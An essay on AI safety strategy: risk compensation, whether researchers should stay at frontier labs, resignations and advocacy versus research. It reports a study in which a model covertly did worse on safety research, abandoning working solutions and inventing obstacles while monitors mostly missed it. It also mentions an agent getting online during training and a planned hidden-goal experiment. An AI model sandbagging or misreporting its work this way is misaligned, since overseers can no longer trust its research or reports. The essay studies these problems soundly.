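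A higher safety score is weak evidence of progress in alignment unless researchers show that the increase didn't come from a more capable model or a badly designed test.

### Safer systems can make developers bolder

A safety gain can disappear if developers respond to it by taking more risk. Economists call this risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. The same may have happened with training models on human feedback, which makes them more reliable and so may have made companies willing to release more capable ones.

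The forum post *Notes on risk compensation* shows that this can happen even without a rival. A developer chooses a capability level *C* after other people have done an amount *S* of safety work. The chance that the AI causes no catastrophe is

**survival = e^(−C/S)**

so twice the capability is exactly as safe as before if there is twice as much safety work. The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better it considers life without the AI than a catastrophe. Raising *C* a little increases the value of survival by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/*S*. The developer stops where these are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*, and the chance of survival is then e^(*k*/*S* − 1).

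If *k* is positive, as it is for anyone who would rather live without AI than die from it, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. With very little safety work, the developer considers the system too dangerous to build. Once there is enough, the developer builds it and keeps making it more capable. But there is usually a limit to how much capability is worth having, and in the last column that limit is 3. In both columns *k* is 1.

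| Safety work *S* | Survival if capability has no limit | Survival if capability stops at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 38% | 90% |

Aeroplanes followed roughly the path in the last column. Hardly anyone would fly today if planes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so fewer people would die in crashes than do now. But airlines would gain very little by flying more recklessly, so later safety improvements saved lives. Researchers have found especially strong evidence of risk compensation in car racing, where a little more speed can win the race.

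*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) studies the same problem with competing companies. In its model, a company can get more performance by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, so companies push for more performance to beat their rivals. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that this can cancel the whole safety gain when companies care somewhat about safety and are still well below the highest performance they could reach. Once they reach that limit, they can't turn extra safety into more performance, so any further safety gain lowers the risk. A small breakthrough may therefore leave the risk unchanged, but one large enough to bring companies up to the limit reduces it. The total risk can even rise, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers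 unlikely in practice.

A variation on Armstrong and colleagues' race model shows why the kind of safety research matters. When two teams hate to lose and know nothing about each other's capability, each takes half of the possible precautions and the risk of disaster is 50%. Suppose researchers invent a protection that prevents a fraction *b* of the disasters that careless teams would have caused. The teams then have less reason to take precautions. The risk rises to 60% at *b* = 0.2 and to 67% at *b* = 1/3, where the teams have dropped every precaution. Beyond that point they have none left to drop, so stronger protection lowers the risk, to 50% at *b* = 0.5 and 20% at *b* = 0.8.

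Suppose instead that researchers halve the speed that a team loses by taking precautions. Both teams then take every precaution, and the risk falls to zero. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) has a similar result, in which developers remain careful even in a close race if safety reduces their performance little or not at all. In a race, research that reduces the speed or performance lost to precautions is therefore more promising than research that makes it less dangerous to skip them.

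We don't know how much more boldly AI developers act when the risk falls. Fernández Domingos and Han's race game provides some hopeful evidence, because participants played only a little more boldly when a setback was less likely. When the maximum risk fell from 60% to 10%, the risk to a player with average behaviour fell from about 34% to about 6%, so bolder play offset only about 3% of the improvement. But the participants were playing for a small prize, and a company with billions of dollars at stake may respond more strongly.

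Compensation can also work in the other direction. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes rushed but reasonable developers. If each gain in usefulness matters less to such a developer than the last, progress in capabilities makes it more willing to give up some usefulness for safety.

### Who uses the method, and for what?

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argues that no technical advance in safety is good in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it and how. An obedient model will help its user build a dangerous AI if asked, and even a truthful model can answer questions for someone with a dangerous project. Interpretability tools help developers understand their systems, and so build the next ones faster. Critch thinks safety advances almost always speed up AI, and companies can use better control over a model's behaviour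 almost immediately, in both their products and their research. He doesn't oppose the work, and thinks faster progress is sometimes safer, but he wants researchers to consider who will receive their results before assuming the results will help.

One reader objected that this describes an aligned AI that people misused. If the main danger is that nobody can control a superintelligence, a method for controlling it helps on average, even if some of its users are bad. But the method could make things worse if the main danger is that a dictator or a criminal will control the superintelligence.

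Almost nobody wants to lose control of their own AI, so the value of methods for preventing that depends less on who uses them. This is the best answer to Critch, but a careless developer who wants to keep control may still refuse to pay for a good method, or use it as an excuse to go faster.

His argument also affects how researchers should publish. Another reader praised demonstrations of danger, such as one that showed how easily anyone could remove the safeguards from Meta's open-weight Llama models. A third pointed out that the demonstration was useful because it was public. If a shady company had kept the same technique to itself, it would only have learned how to remove safeguards.

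### When AI does the alignment research

AI may soon do most of the work in both alignment and capabilities. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study of AI research tasks, one human attempt cost as much as 32 attempts by Claude Opus 5.5. If AI becomes that much cheaper than people at alignment research too, a researcher who spends 2026 on a problem may save AI systems only a few weeks of work in 2028. Christiano also expected most useful safety work to come late, when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones.

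The case for human work on alignment now is that someone has to align the AIs that do research before anyone can rely on them. Alignment is also hard to delegate, because AI does best at research when it can quickly find out whether an idea worked. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks came with a scoring method, but many alignment problems have none. And if AI speeds up capabilities research as well, people will have less time to notice when an AI's alignment work is bad. So the value of human work is shifting from problems that AI will soon solve easily to the problem of how to check an AI's research.

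OpenAI has found an AI model doing worse work on safety without admitting it. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes giving the model matched coding tasks with different explanations of their purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when told the work was safety research, and about 16% when told it was capabilities research. If that gap held for research in general, a company that divided its AI labour equally between the two would get only about 60% as much done on safety as on capabilities.

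Astra may have had something like a moral reason for doing poor work. Its results were worse where it expressed ethical doubts, and some of the tasks were unpleasant, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse many of the tasks openly. Astra instead did them poorly without saying so, which is worse than a refusal for a researcher who relies on the result.

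The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so the problem appeared in a more capable model that looked better aligned on other tests. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI could measure the gap only by having the model do equivalent work under two descriptions. Checking research this way would roughly double its cost.

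## Should safety researchers work inside the leading companies?

Only OpenAI could have found that GPT-6 Astra's covert neglect of safety work grew during reinforcement learning, because nobody else had the model's earlier versions. Many alignment researchers take jobs at frontier developers to get this kind of access. But their work may also help those companies compete. Some critics want researchers to refuse such jobs, which would constrain the companies by depriving them of skilled staff. In autumn 2026, a series of resignations made this old disagreement public.

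### Building it first

The oldest argument for working inside the leading companies is that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so people who understand the danger should do it first. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. His co-founder Demis Hassabis said that as AI approached superintelligence, it might be best to stop improving the systems and study them in minute detail. Scott Alexander speculated on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that DeepMind had hoped to gather the best researchers under careful leaders so that nobody would need to race.

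*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) traces how money and people moved from AI safety into AI companies. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, directed $30 million to OpenAI and received a seat on its board. Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI and started their company in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they believed that leading on safety required building advanced models as well as doing theory.

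Alexander could see the appeal of one careful team with a clear lead. But he thought OpenAI could not claim to have prevented a race, since its creation had probably started one with DeepMind. Landau-Taylor blames the wider safety movement, because its warnings convinced entrepreneurs that AI was the key to the future. In 2013 he asked two of its leaders, including the head of MIRI, why their campaign would help if it might inspire people to build AI faster. Both agreed that it might have this effect, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. From 2015 the movement even invited AI companies to recruit at its conferences.

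Landau-Taylor opposes slowing AI and doubts that superintelligence is near, but his history doesn't depend on either opinion. It doesn't show how fast AI would have developed without these founders. Large companies were already competing for neural-network researchers before OpenAI existed, so some kind of race would probably have happened anyway.

Suppose two careless developers are equally likely to win the race, and each one's system has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful newcomer whose system has only a 20% chance joins them, and all three are equally likely to win. The total risk falls from 60% to about 47%. But if the extra competition makes all three systems more dangerous by over 13 percentage points, the newcomer has increased the total risk. An increase of that size is possible. In one version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, adding a third team raises the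 risk from 50% to 67%, although that team is no more careful than the others.

The newcomer also has to stay careful. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an exchange between Dario Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei pointed to Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 and for export controls, its delay of Mythos, and its refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Calvin pointed to its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and its decision to drop a promise to stop training. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples cost the company a good deal, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. The examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety, but they don't make up for a faster race if its spending pushes rivals to spend more too.

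### The people who left

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had worked on training new models, which is capabilities research rather than safety research. He left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had no financial reason to exaggerate how powerful Anthropic's technology was. In WYSO's interview *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he compared superintelligence to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. He said that people who see a rival carrying the ring decide that neither they nor politicians can stop the rival, so they must reach superintelligence first and do it safely.

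Coxon called accepting this race a "hubristic gamble". In his resignation post, which Financial Express (2026) quoted, he wrote that nobody should try to rush alignment without extraordinary confidence that there was no better way. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake.

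Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for a more practical reason. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that governments won't find the will to restrain AI while outsiders can't see what is happening at the frontier. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down would also risk antitrust liability. He decided to join METR to show that independent checks on the companies are possible. He would consider it a success just to hold AI progress at its present pace.

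David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases and helped write the document setting out when OpenAI considers a model too risky to release. He objected to the company releasing systems, finding problems and then improving the safeguards, because failures grow as models become more capable. Robinson wanted developers to operate more like nuclear power plants and thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*.

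On 8 October Yoshua Bengio addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that he had once played down warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved. He asked them to consider honestly whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards disaster. He acknowledged that employees have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that safety work at the companies does too little to slow the race and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected each company's belief that it must win because only it would use AI morally, since he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

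Bengio wants people who leave to join organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that won't scheme and will respect human safety instructions. So he was recruiting as well as giving moral advice. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, about what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure every two days.

### The people who stay

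Few people at the companies seem to have answered Bengio directly, but critics had already attacked his alternative. In a podcast recorded in April, Wiblin told Bengio that critics doubted LawZero's design would be as technically sound in practice as he believes. They also thought it might arrive too late to matter, because frontier models improve so quickly and cost so much to match. If the critics are right, a researcher who moves to LawZero gives up influence over the systems most likely to be dangerous in order to work on one that may never compete with them.

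Some safety jobs exist only inside a company. After nearly seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Outsiders can't write the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, though they can criticise them. Other work requires inside access mainly because the models available to outsiders are older. In 2023 Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic planned to give a version of Claude a secret goal, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and test whether ordinary training on human feedback would remove the deception. Outside researchers can now do similar experiments on open-weight models, but those are months behind the best closed ones.

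Hubinger is the most prominent researcher who shares Coxon's fears but stays at Anthropic. He wrote that Coxon was correct about the danger, and that Anthropic was trying its best but still had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that concern rises with seniority and that researchers have only methods that can "nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Marks said the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

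Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* mocked Hubinger by asking whether making that plan wasn't his job. That would be a serious criticism if he could get closer to a plan somewhere else, but nobody has shown that he could. Neel Nanda's condition for staying at Google DeepMind, that his work must directly reduce the risk, is more useful, though such a condition is hard to apply to oneself. According to The Bhutanese, Coxon said that many colleagues agreed with him about the danger but had accepted the race with an "atmosphere of almost resignation". They thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

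### What happens if one person leaves?

Benton says his colleagues felt torn, because less conscientious people might replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. To decide, an employee needs to estimate what would happen to the job, the company's safety decisions and its speed if they left.

Speed is the easiest of these to estimate. Suppose a company has 2,000 equally productive researchers working on capabilities, and one leaves. If nobody fills the job, a year's work takes the others about four extra hours. If the company hires someone 90% as productive, the delay is about 26 minutes. Real departures are more disruptive because they can interrupt projects, unsettle colleagues and force companies to keep paying to recruit from the same small group, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Even so, an ordinary employee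 can't slow a large company much by resigning.

People often justify staying in a job by arguing that someone else would fill it, but this argument also weakens the case for safety jobs. Suppose a safety researcher would reduce the chance that the company's system causes a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If a successor would achieve 80% as much, staying reduces the risk by only 0.02 points, and the researcher could easily do more good at METR. If the company would leave the job empty, staying reduces the risk by the full 0.1 points. The reduction could be even larger if the successor would approve a dangerous release that the current researcher would oppose.

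A junior researcher in a popular field is therefore probably easy to replace. Someone with unusual expertise, or with enough standing to tell executives that a model isn't ready, has a much better reason to stay. Capabilities researchers like Coxon have a weaker excuse when they say that someone less careful would take their place, because they mostly don't make the safety decisions and their own work adds to the danger.

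It also matters which company the person works for. In the earlier example, each percentage point of the chance of winning that shifts from the careless developer to the careful one lowers the total risk by 0.4 points, so helping a careful company stay ahead can be worth a lot. But if the companies are almost equally dangerous, as MIRI more or less believes, it is worth very little, and the fear of a less responsible competitor hardly justifies the work. Bengio and the people who stay at Anthropic disagree mainly about how much the companies differ in how dangerous they are.

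A resignation can also attract attention. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, although more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the greater attention to reach and political circumstances more than to the argument. Other researchers who resign can't count on the same response. Less than a month after Coxon's post, Robinson admitted that resigning from an AI company in protest had become "something of a cliché". Coxon's warning also gained credibility because Hubinger and Marks confirmed it from inside Anthropic, which they could do only because they had stayed.

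### Do insiders change decisions?

Safety staff sometimes halt work on a model. OpenAI's tests led it to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, and its monitoring detected an agent that got online during training. In July, Sam Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But on 28 August the company began training a model significantly more powerful than the best one it had released. These decisions delayed particular models but did not change OpenAI's plan to build stronger ones.

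Staff have had less success challenging a company's priorities. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, left in 2024 after long disagreements with its leaders, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) names eight other researchers who left around that time, including co-founder John Schulman. At Anthropic, Hubinger's team is responsible for finding where the company may be making safety mistakes. When Hubinger (evhub on LessWrong) asked the forum for criticism, one reader doubted that the team would really challenge the beliefs behind Anthropic's strategy. Another worried that Anthropic had hired so many of the best safety researchers that its influence could distort the whole field's judgement, even if they all meant well.

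OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October shows how easily a company can end this kind of influence. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He says a manager told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Mikita Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter that the two men published with the third researcher, Jasmine Wang, Balesni had removed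 sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI says its investigation found that all three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also refers to a serious breach of trust that the researchers' letter doesn't mention. OpenAI did not describe the breach because it generally keeps employment matters private. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

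The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors within the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. He thinks a better early test is whether OpenAI gives employees clear rules for working with outside groups, which the letter also requested.

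The public evidence doesn't settle whether the researchers are right that OpenAI removed people because they were good at exposing problems, or whether OpenAI had a legitimate reason that it can't fully explain. Even if it did, other employees still don't know exactly what they may tell an outside evaluator. Many will probably share less in either case. Before the dismissals, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

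The dismissals don't show that the three should have left earlier. One observer whom Mowshowitz quotes considers them central to the July letter on pacing AI, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident and the effort to agree on monitoring standards across companies. Korbak, at least, could not have done his part of that investigation from outside OpenAI. But an employee who plans to object when the danger becomes serious may be removed first, which is a reason to support outside checks while still employed.

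### Leaving together

Companies would find it harder to replace researchers who left in a coordinated group. In the earlier example, one researcher left and a successor did 90% of the work, so the company lost 10%. If more than a thousand people left at once, companies might be able to replace only half of their work, and each departure would then mean five times as much lost work.

Wang guessed that the 1,386 signatories of the July letter made up 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. If 9% of staff left and nobody replaced them, a year's progress would take about five weeks longer, assuming all employees contribute equally. If companies replaced half of the lost work, the delay would be about two and a half weeks. The delay could be longer because the signatories included senior people such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. It could also be shorter because companies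 are giving more of their research to AI. According to Calvin, Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Staff who hope to use their leverage later may therefore have less of it.

Signing the employees' open letter was much easier than leaving would be. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Employees who walked out would lose their salaries and perhaps their equity, and some foreign employees could lose their visas.

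Staff can also act together without resigning. After Coxon left, employees at several companies urged executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Amodei published his essay on slowing down four days after Coxon's announcement. The timing suggests that staff pressure may have influenced him, but executives were also responding to a public outcry and security incidents over the summer. A new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. One of its organisers, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin, asked those who remain to consider "how to use your leverage in staying".

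Employees have shown that they can force a company to reverse a major decision. In 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, and he returned five days later after pressure from staff and investors (Fortune, 2025). But Landau-Taylor describes his removal as a failed attempt by safety advocates, so in that case the staff helped defeat them. The employees also had the support of investors, who would probably oppose a walkout that demanded slower development.

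A walkout could also slow the wrong companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reports that when the July letter had 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. If those people left, Anthropic would lose the most staff, and a less careful developer could take the lead. Researchers could avoid this by promising to stop work only if enough people at every frontier developer made the same promise. They would then need many more supporters at companies like Meta, where few employees have signed even the mild letter.

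## Do the two strategies compete or support each other?

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter kept building AI while asking the government for ways to slow it down. People in AI safety had already argued about that combination in October 2025, just after the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The institute's co-founder, the physicist Max Tegmark, described two camps in a LessWrong post titled *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so they want their own company or country to build it first. Camp B doesn't want to race because it expects a race to end in loss of control, tyranny or extinction.

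The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Tegmark offered the new statement to the head of every US frontier AI company, but none signed. He also thought that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to want binding standards like those for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them.

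Many readers declined to choose between the two strategies. One wrote that people should try for global coordination but also prepare for a world where AI development is rushed, and that a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop development on its own. Another, who appeared to work at OpenAI, objected that superintelligence had no agreed definition and that a ban would drive development into secrecy. Tegmark replied to the first objection that legislators could settle the definitions once there was the political will for a ban.

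Events have since blurred his division. Nine months later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the employees' letter (Fortune, 2026). By September, many leaders and researchers at the companies thought they couldn't safely slow the race on their own and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Someone can therefore race and ask for constraint at the same time, although asking for the means to slow down commits a company to much less than a ban would.

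### Preparing for a race while trying to stop it

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, replaced the camps with two plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. People who think alignment is hard will lean towards Plan 1, and people who think an international halt is harder still will lean towards Plan 2. But the plans aren't opposed, and the post encourages people working on one to support the other.

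It also argues that Plan 2 gets far more money, so even someone with more faith in Plan 2 might do more good by funding Plan 1. Staff counts from 2025 fit this claim, since advocacy groups had only about 80 people. Much other policy work doesn't count towards Plan 1 because it has nothing to do with stopping a race. A person can also endorse Plan 1 while expecting it to fail, as long as they think that successfully stopping the race internationally would be better than what will happen otherwise.

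The post drew several objections. One reader thought that people should choose a plan more by how neglected it is than by whether they believe in it. If nearly everyone expected a catastrophe and nobody prepared for the chance that a little safety work would prevent it, a pessimist should do that work. Another thought the two strategies conflict directly, because people who have given up on stopping the race may want their own side to go faster. A third worried that if hundreds of experts work on technical alignment problems, politicians who oppose a halt can ask why those experts aren't calling for one.

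Readers also disagreed about whether the people working on Plan 2 were sincere. The post described a group who want status and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they would do it most safely. One commenter replied that some people had followed the whole argument that alignment is hard and didn't find it convincing. They might also doubt Plan 1 for reasons unrelated to status, such as a fear that a long pause would become unstable or create a bureaucracy that stifles harmless innovation.

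The post is right that a field can pursue both plans. A person with one career has a harder choice, and the objection about signals suggests that doing both may have drawbacks even for the field.

### What each strategy gives the other

Delaying AI development is much more useful if researchers spend the time making it safer. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and resumed under tighter controls, according to The Standard's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Without staff who knew how to tighten those controls, the company would have resumed training with the same problem.

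In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares deciding when to build superintelligence to deciding when to have heart surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease faces a small risk of dying each day without surgery and a much larger risk on the day of the operation. Similarly, while the world waits to build superintelligence, people will go on dying of diseases that AI might have cured. Waiting makes sense only while alignment research is making superintelligence safer fast enough to make up for those deaths.

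Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a slowdown could let "societal structures and alignment research" keep up with AI. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did the same, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. It would therefore need some way to check that nobody was secretly training a more powerful model.

Designing such checks is technical research, even though its purpose is to constrain developers. MIRI's governance team, for example, wants to know how engineers could make tamper-proof devices that show what a chip is doing, and which laws would require them. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND, an American think tank, thinks nobody knows which policy will turn out best. It therefore wants the US government to keep its options open by investing now in both AI safety and technology to verify agreements.

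Research also produces the evidence that politicians cite. In August 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer cited the summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic when he called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026)). The public knows about most of Anthropic's cases only because the company's staff searched its test records. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release would depend even more on researchers, because it would need tests that a deceptive model can't pass, and nobody has those yet.

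### Where they get in each other's way

The two strategies compete for some of the same donors. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* left open whether Coefficient Giving opposed a halt or was merely uncomfortable with such a radical idea. A few months later Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, gave $10 million to MIRI, which campaigns for a halt (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026). The gift was about a fortieth of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025, so donors haven't abandoned research for advocacy.

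Alignment research and campaigning compete for fewer people than they seem to, because a campaign can recruit almost anyone. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI. Its supporters don't need to understand neural networks. The two strategies mostly compete for the few people who can explain the technology and are also good with politicians.

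Relations with companies are more delicate. Someone at a leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed the superintelligence statement if he hadn't feared for his career. The commenter from OpenAI didn't expect signing to hurt colleagues' careers, but a year later the company dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over what they could share with outsiders. As a partial remedy, Tegmark let worried employees promise to sign if five or ten colleagues did too.

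A successful safety result can also become a reason to go ahead with AI development. If a company reports that its new model never exceeded its authority in a test, it has a good argument for releasing the model, and a politician who dislikes regulation has a good argument for leaving the company alone. The result may be true but cover only the failures that the test looked for. Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing what their methods can't do, as Evan Hubinger did when he wrote that Anthropic lacked a plan for superintelligence. If he had stayed silent, people might have taken more reassurance from his job than they should have.

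### What is a day of delay worth?

Alignment researchers who want more time could go and try to get it. Akash (2022), in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, urged more people to do this. A simple model, invented here and much cruder than the real choice, shows the attraction. Suppose that alignment progress is the number of researchers, *N*, multiplied by the number of years before dangerous AI arrives, *T*. If one researcher moves to advocacy, the field loses *T* person-years of work. If that person delays dangerous AI by *c* years, everyone else can work for *c* years longer, which adds about *c* × *N* person-years. The move pays if

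**c > T / N**

With 1,000 researchers and five years, *c* has to be more than 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. A career that delayed AI by two days would be better than one spent on research.

Linch, a reader of Akash's post, found this argument appealing but also had the opposite intuition. Linch reasoned that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people working on capabilities, so buying time should be about 100 times less efficient than alignment research. The model gives the same ratio. If an advocate persuades one of the 30,000 to quit for the whole five years, dangerous AI arrives about an hour and a half later. With 300 alignment researchers, the advocate has to delay it by six days to break even, which means persuading 100 people to quit.

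Linch's figure assumes that advocates win over researchers one at a time. A law that limits a handful of companies could achieve far more, but no law so far has visibly delayed a model. Advocacy also seems to face a higher bar when the calculation covers the whole field rather than one person. If the 490 non-technical staff of 2025 had all joined the 620 technical staff as equally good researchers, the field would have gained as much as from a delay of nearly four years. Many of the non-technical staff never set out to delay anything, and some may reduce the danger in other ways, but they have achieved nothing close to a four-year delay.

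The threshold for one person changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Delay needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1,000 equal researchers, five years left | 1.8 days |
| Only two years left | 18 hours |
| The person is ten times as productive as the average researcher | 18 days |
| The person is a tenth as productive | 4 hours |
| There is a one in ten chance that the delay applies to every developer, and otherwise it gains no time | 18 days |
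| AI does the work of 20,000 more researchers in the last year, and the delay extends that year | 2 hours |

In the model, a delay counts only if it holds back whoever would have built dangerous AI first. OpenAI's two-week halt gave the world two more weeks only if no competitor was about to overtake OpenAI. If a campaign slows only the careful developers, as Scott Alexander feared, *c* can be negative even when the campaign succeeds.

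Research may not add up this way either. If progress depends on total person-years but slows as they accumulate, the threshold stays the same, because a lost person-year and a gained one are still worth equal amounts. The threshold falls if some of the work has to happen in sequence. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research that more people can't speed up. If it does, losing one researcher hardly slows the work, and progress depends almost entirely on how much time is available. Exceptional researchers raise the threshold, as the table shows.

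The last row assumes that AI will do most alignment research shortly before dangerous systems arrive. A day of delay in that final year would then be worth 21 times as much as a day now. Grace lists a related objection to slowing AI early, which is that safety work may be best done just before somebody builds the risky system. But companies will probably be least willing to wait then, and the AI doing the research may do it badly, as GPT-6 Astra did. A person who made the AI's work 0.1% more useful in that year would add 20 person-years, four times what they would contribute directly in five years. This strengthens the case for research on how to check AI's work, even for someone who accepts the rest of the model.

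Hardly anyone knows their own *c*. A 1% chance of delaying every developer by six months is worth an expected delay of 1.8 days, which only just breaks even in the first row. Most advocates will change nothing, and some may bring dangerous AI closer. For example, early warnings about superintelligence helped inspire the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI.

Even if these guesses are wrong, the model implies that when a fixed number of people split between the two strategies, at least half should do research, however good the advocates are, because the time advocates gain helps only to the extent that researchers use it. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and each advocate gains a hundredth of a year, or about 3.7 days. The best split is then 750 researchers and 250 advocates. They would get 12.5% more research done than 1,000 researchers with no delay, provided that the advocates did gain two and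 a half years between them.

### An institute that changed strategy

MIRI has tried three strategies. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. He soon decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematical foundations, and in 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, wrote that this programme had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue.

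MIRI spent two years looking for a better plan. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, OpenAI's new models in 2023 were more impressive than some of the staff had expected, which left less time for research. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader opened by asking attendees for their probability of doom, while senators took notes. MIRI then made an international halt its main objective, together with public communication, and gave research lower priority than either. Bourgon wrote that the new plan seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he knew of looked worse.

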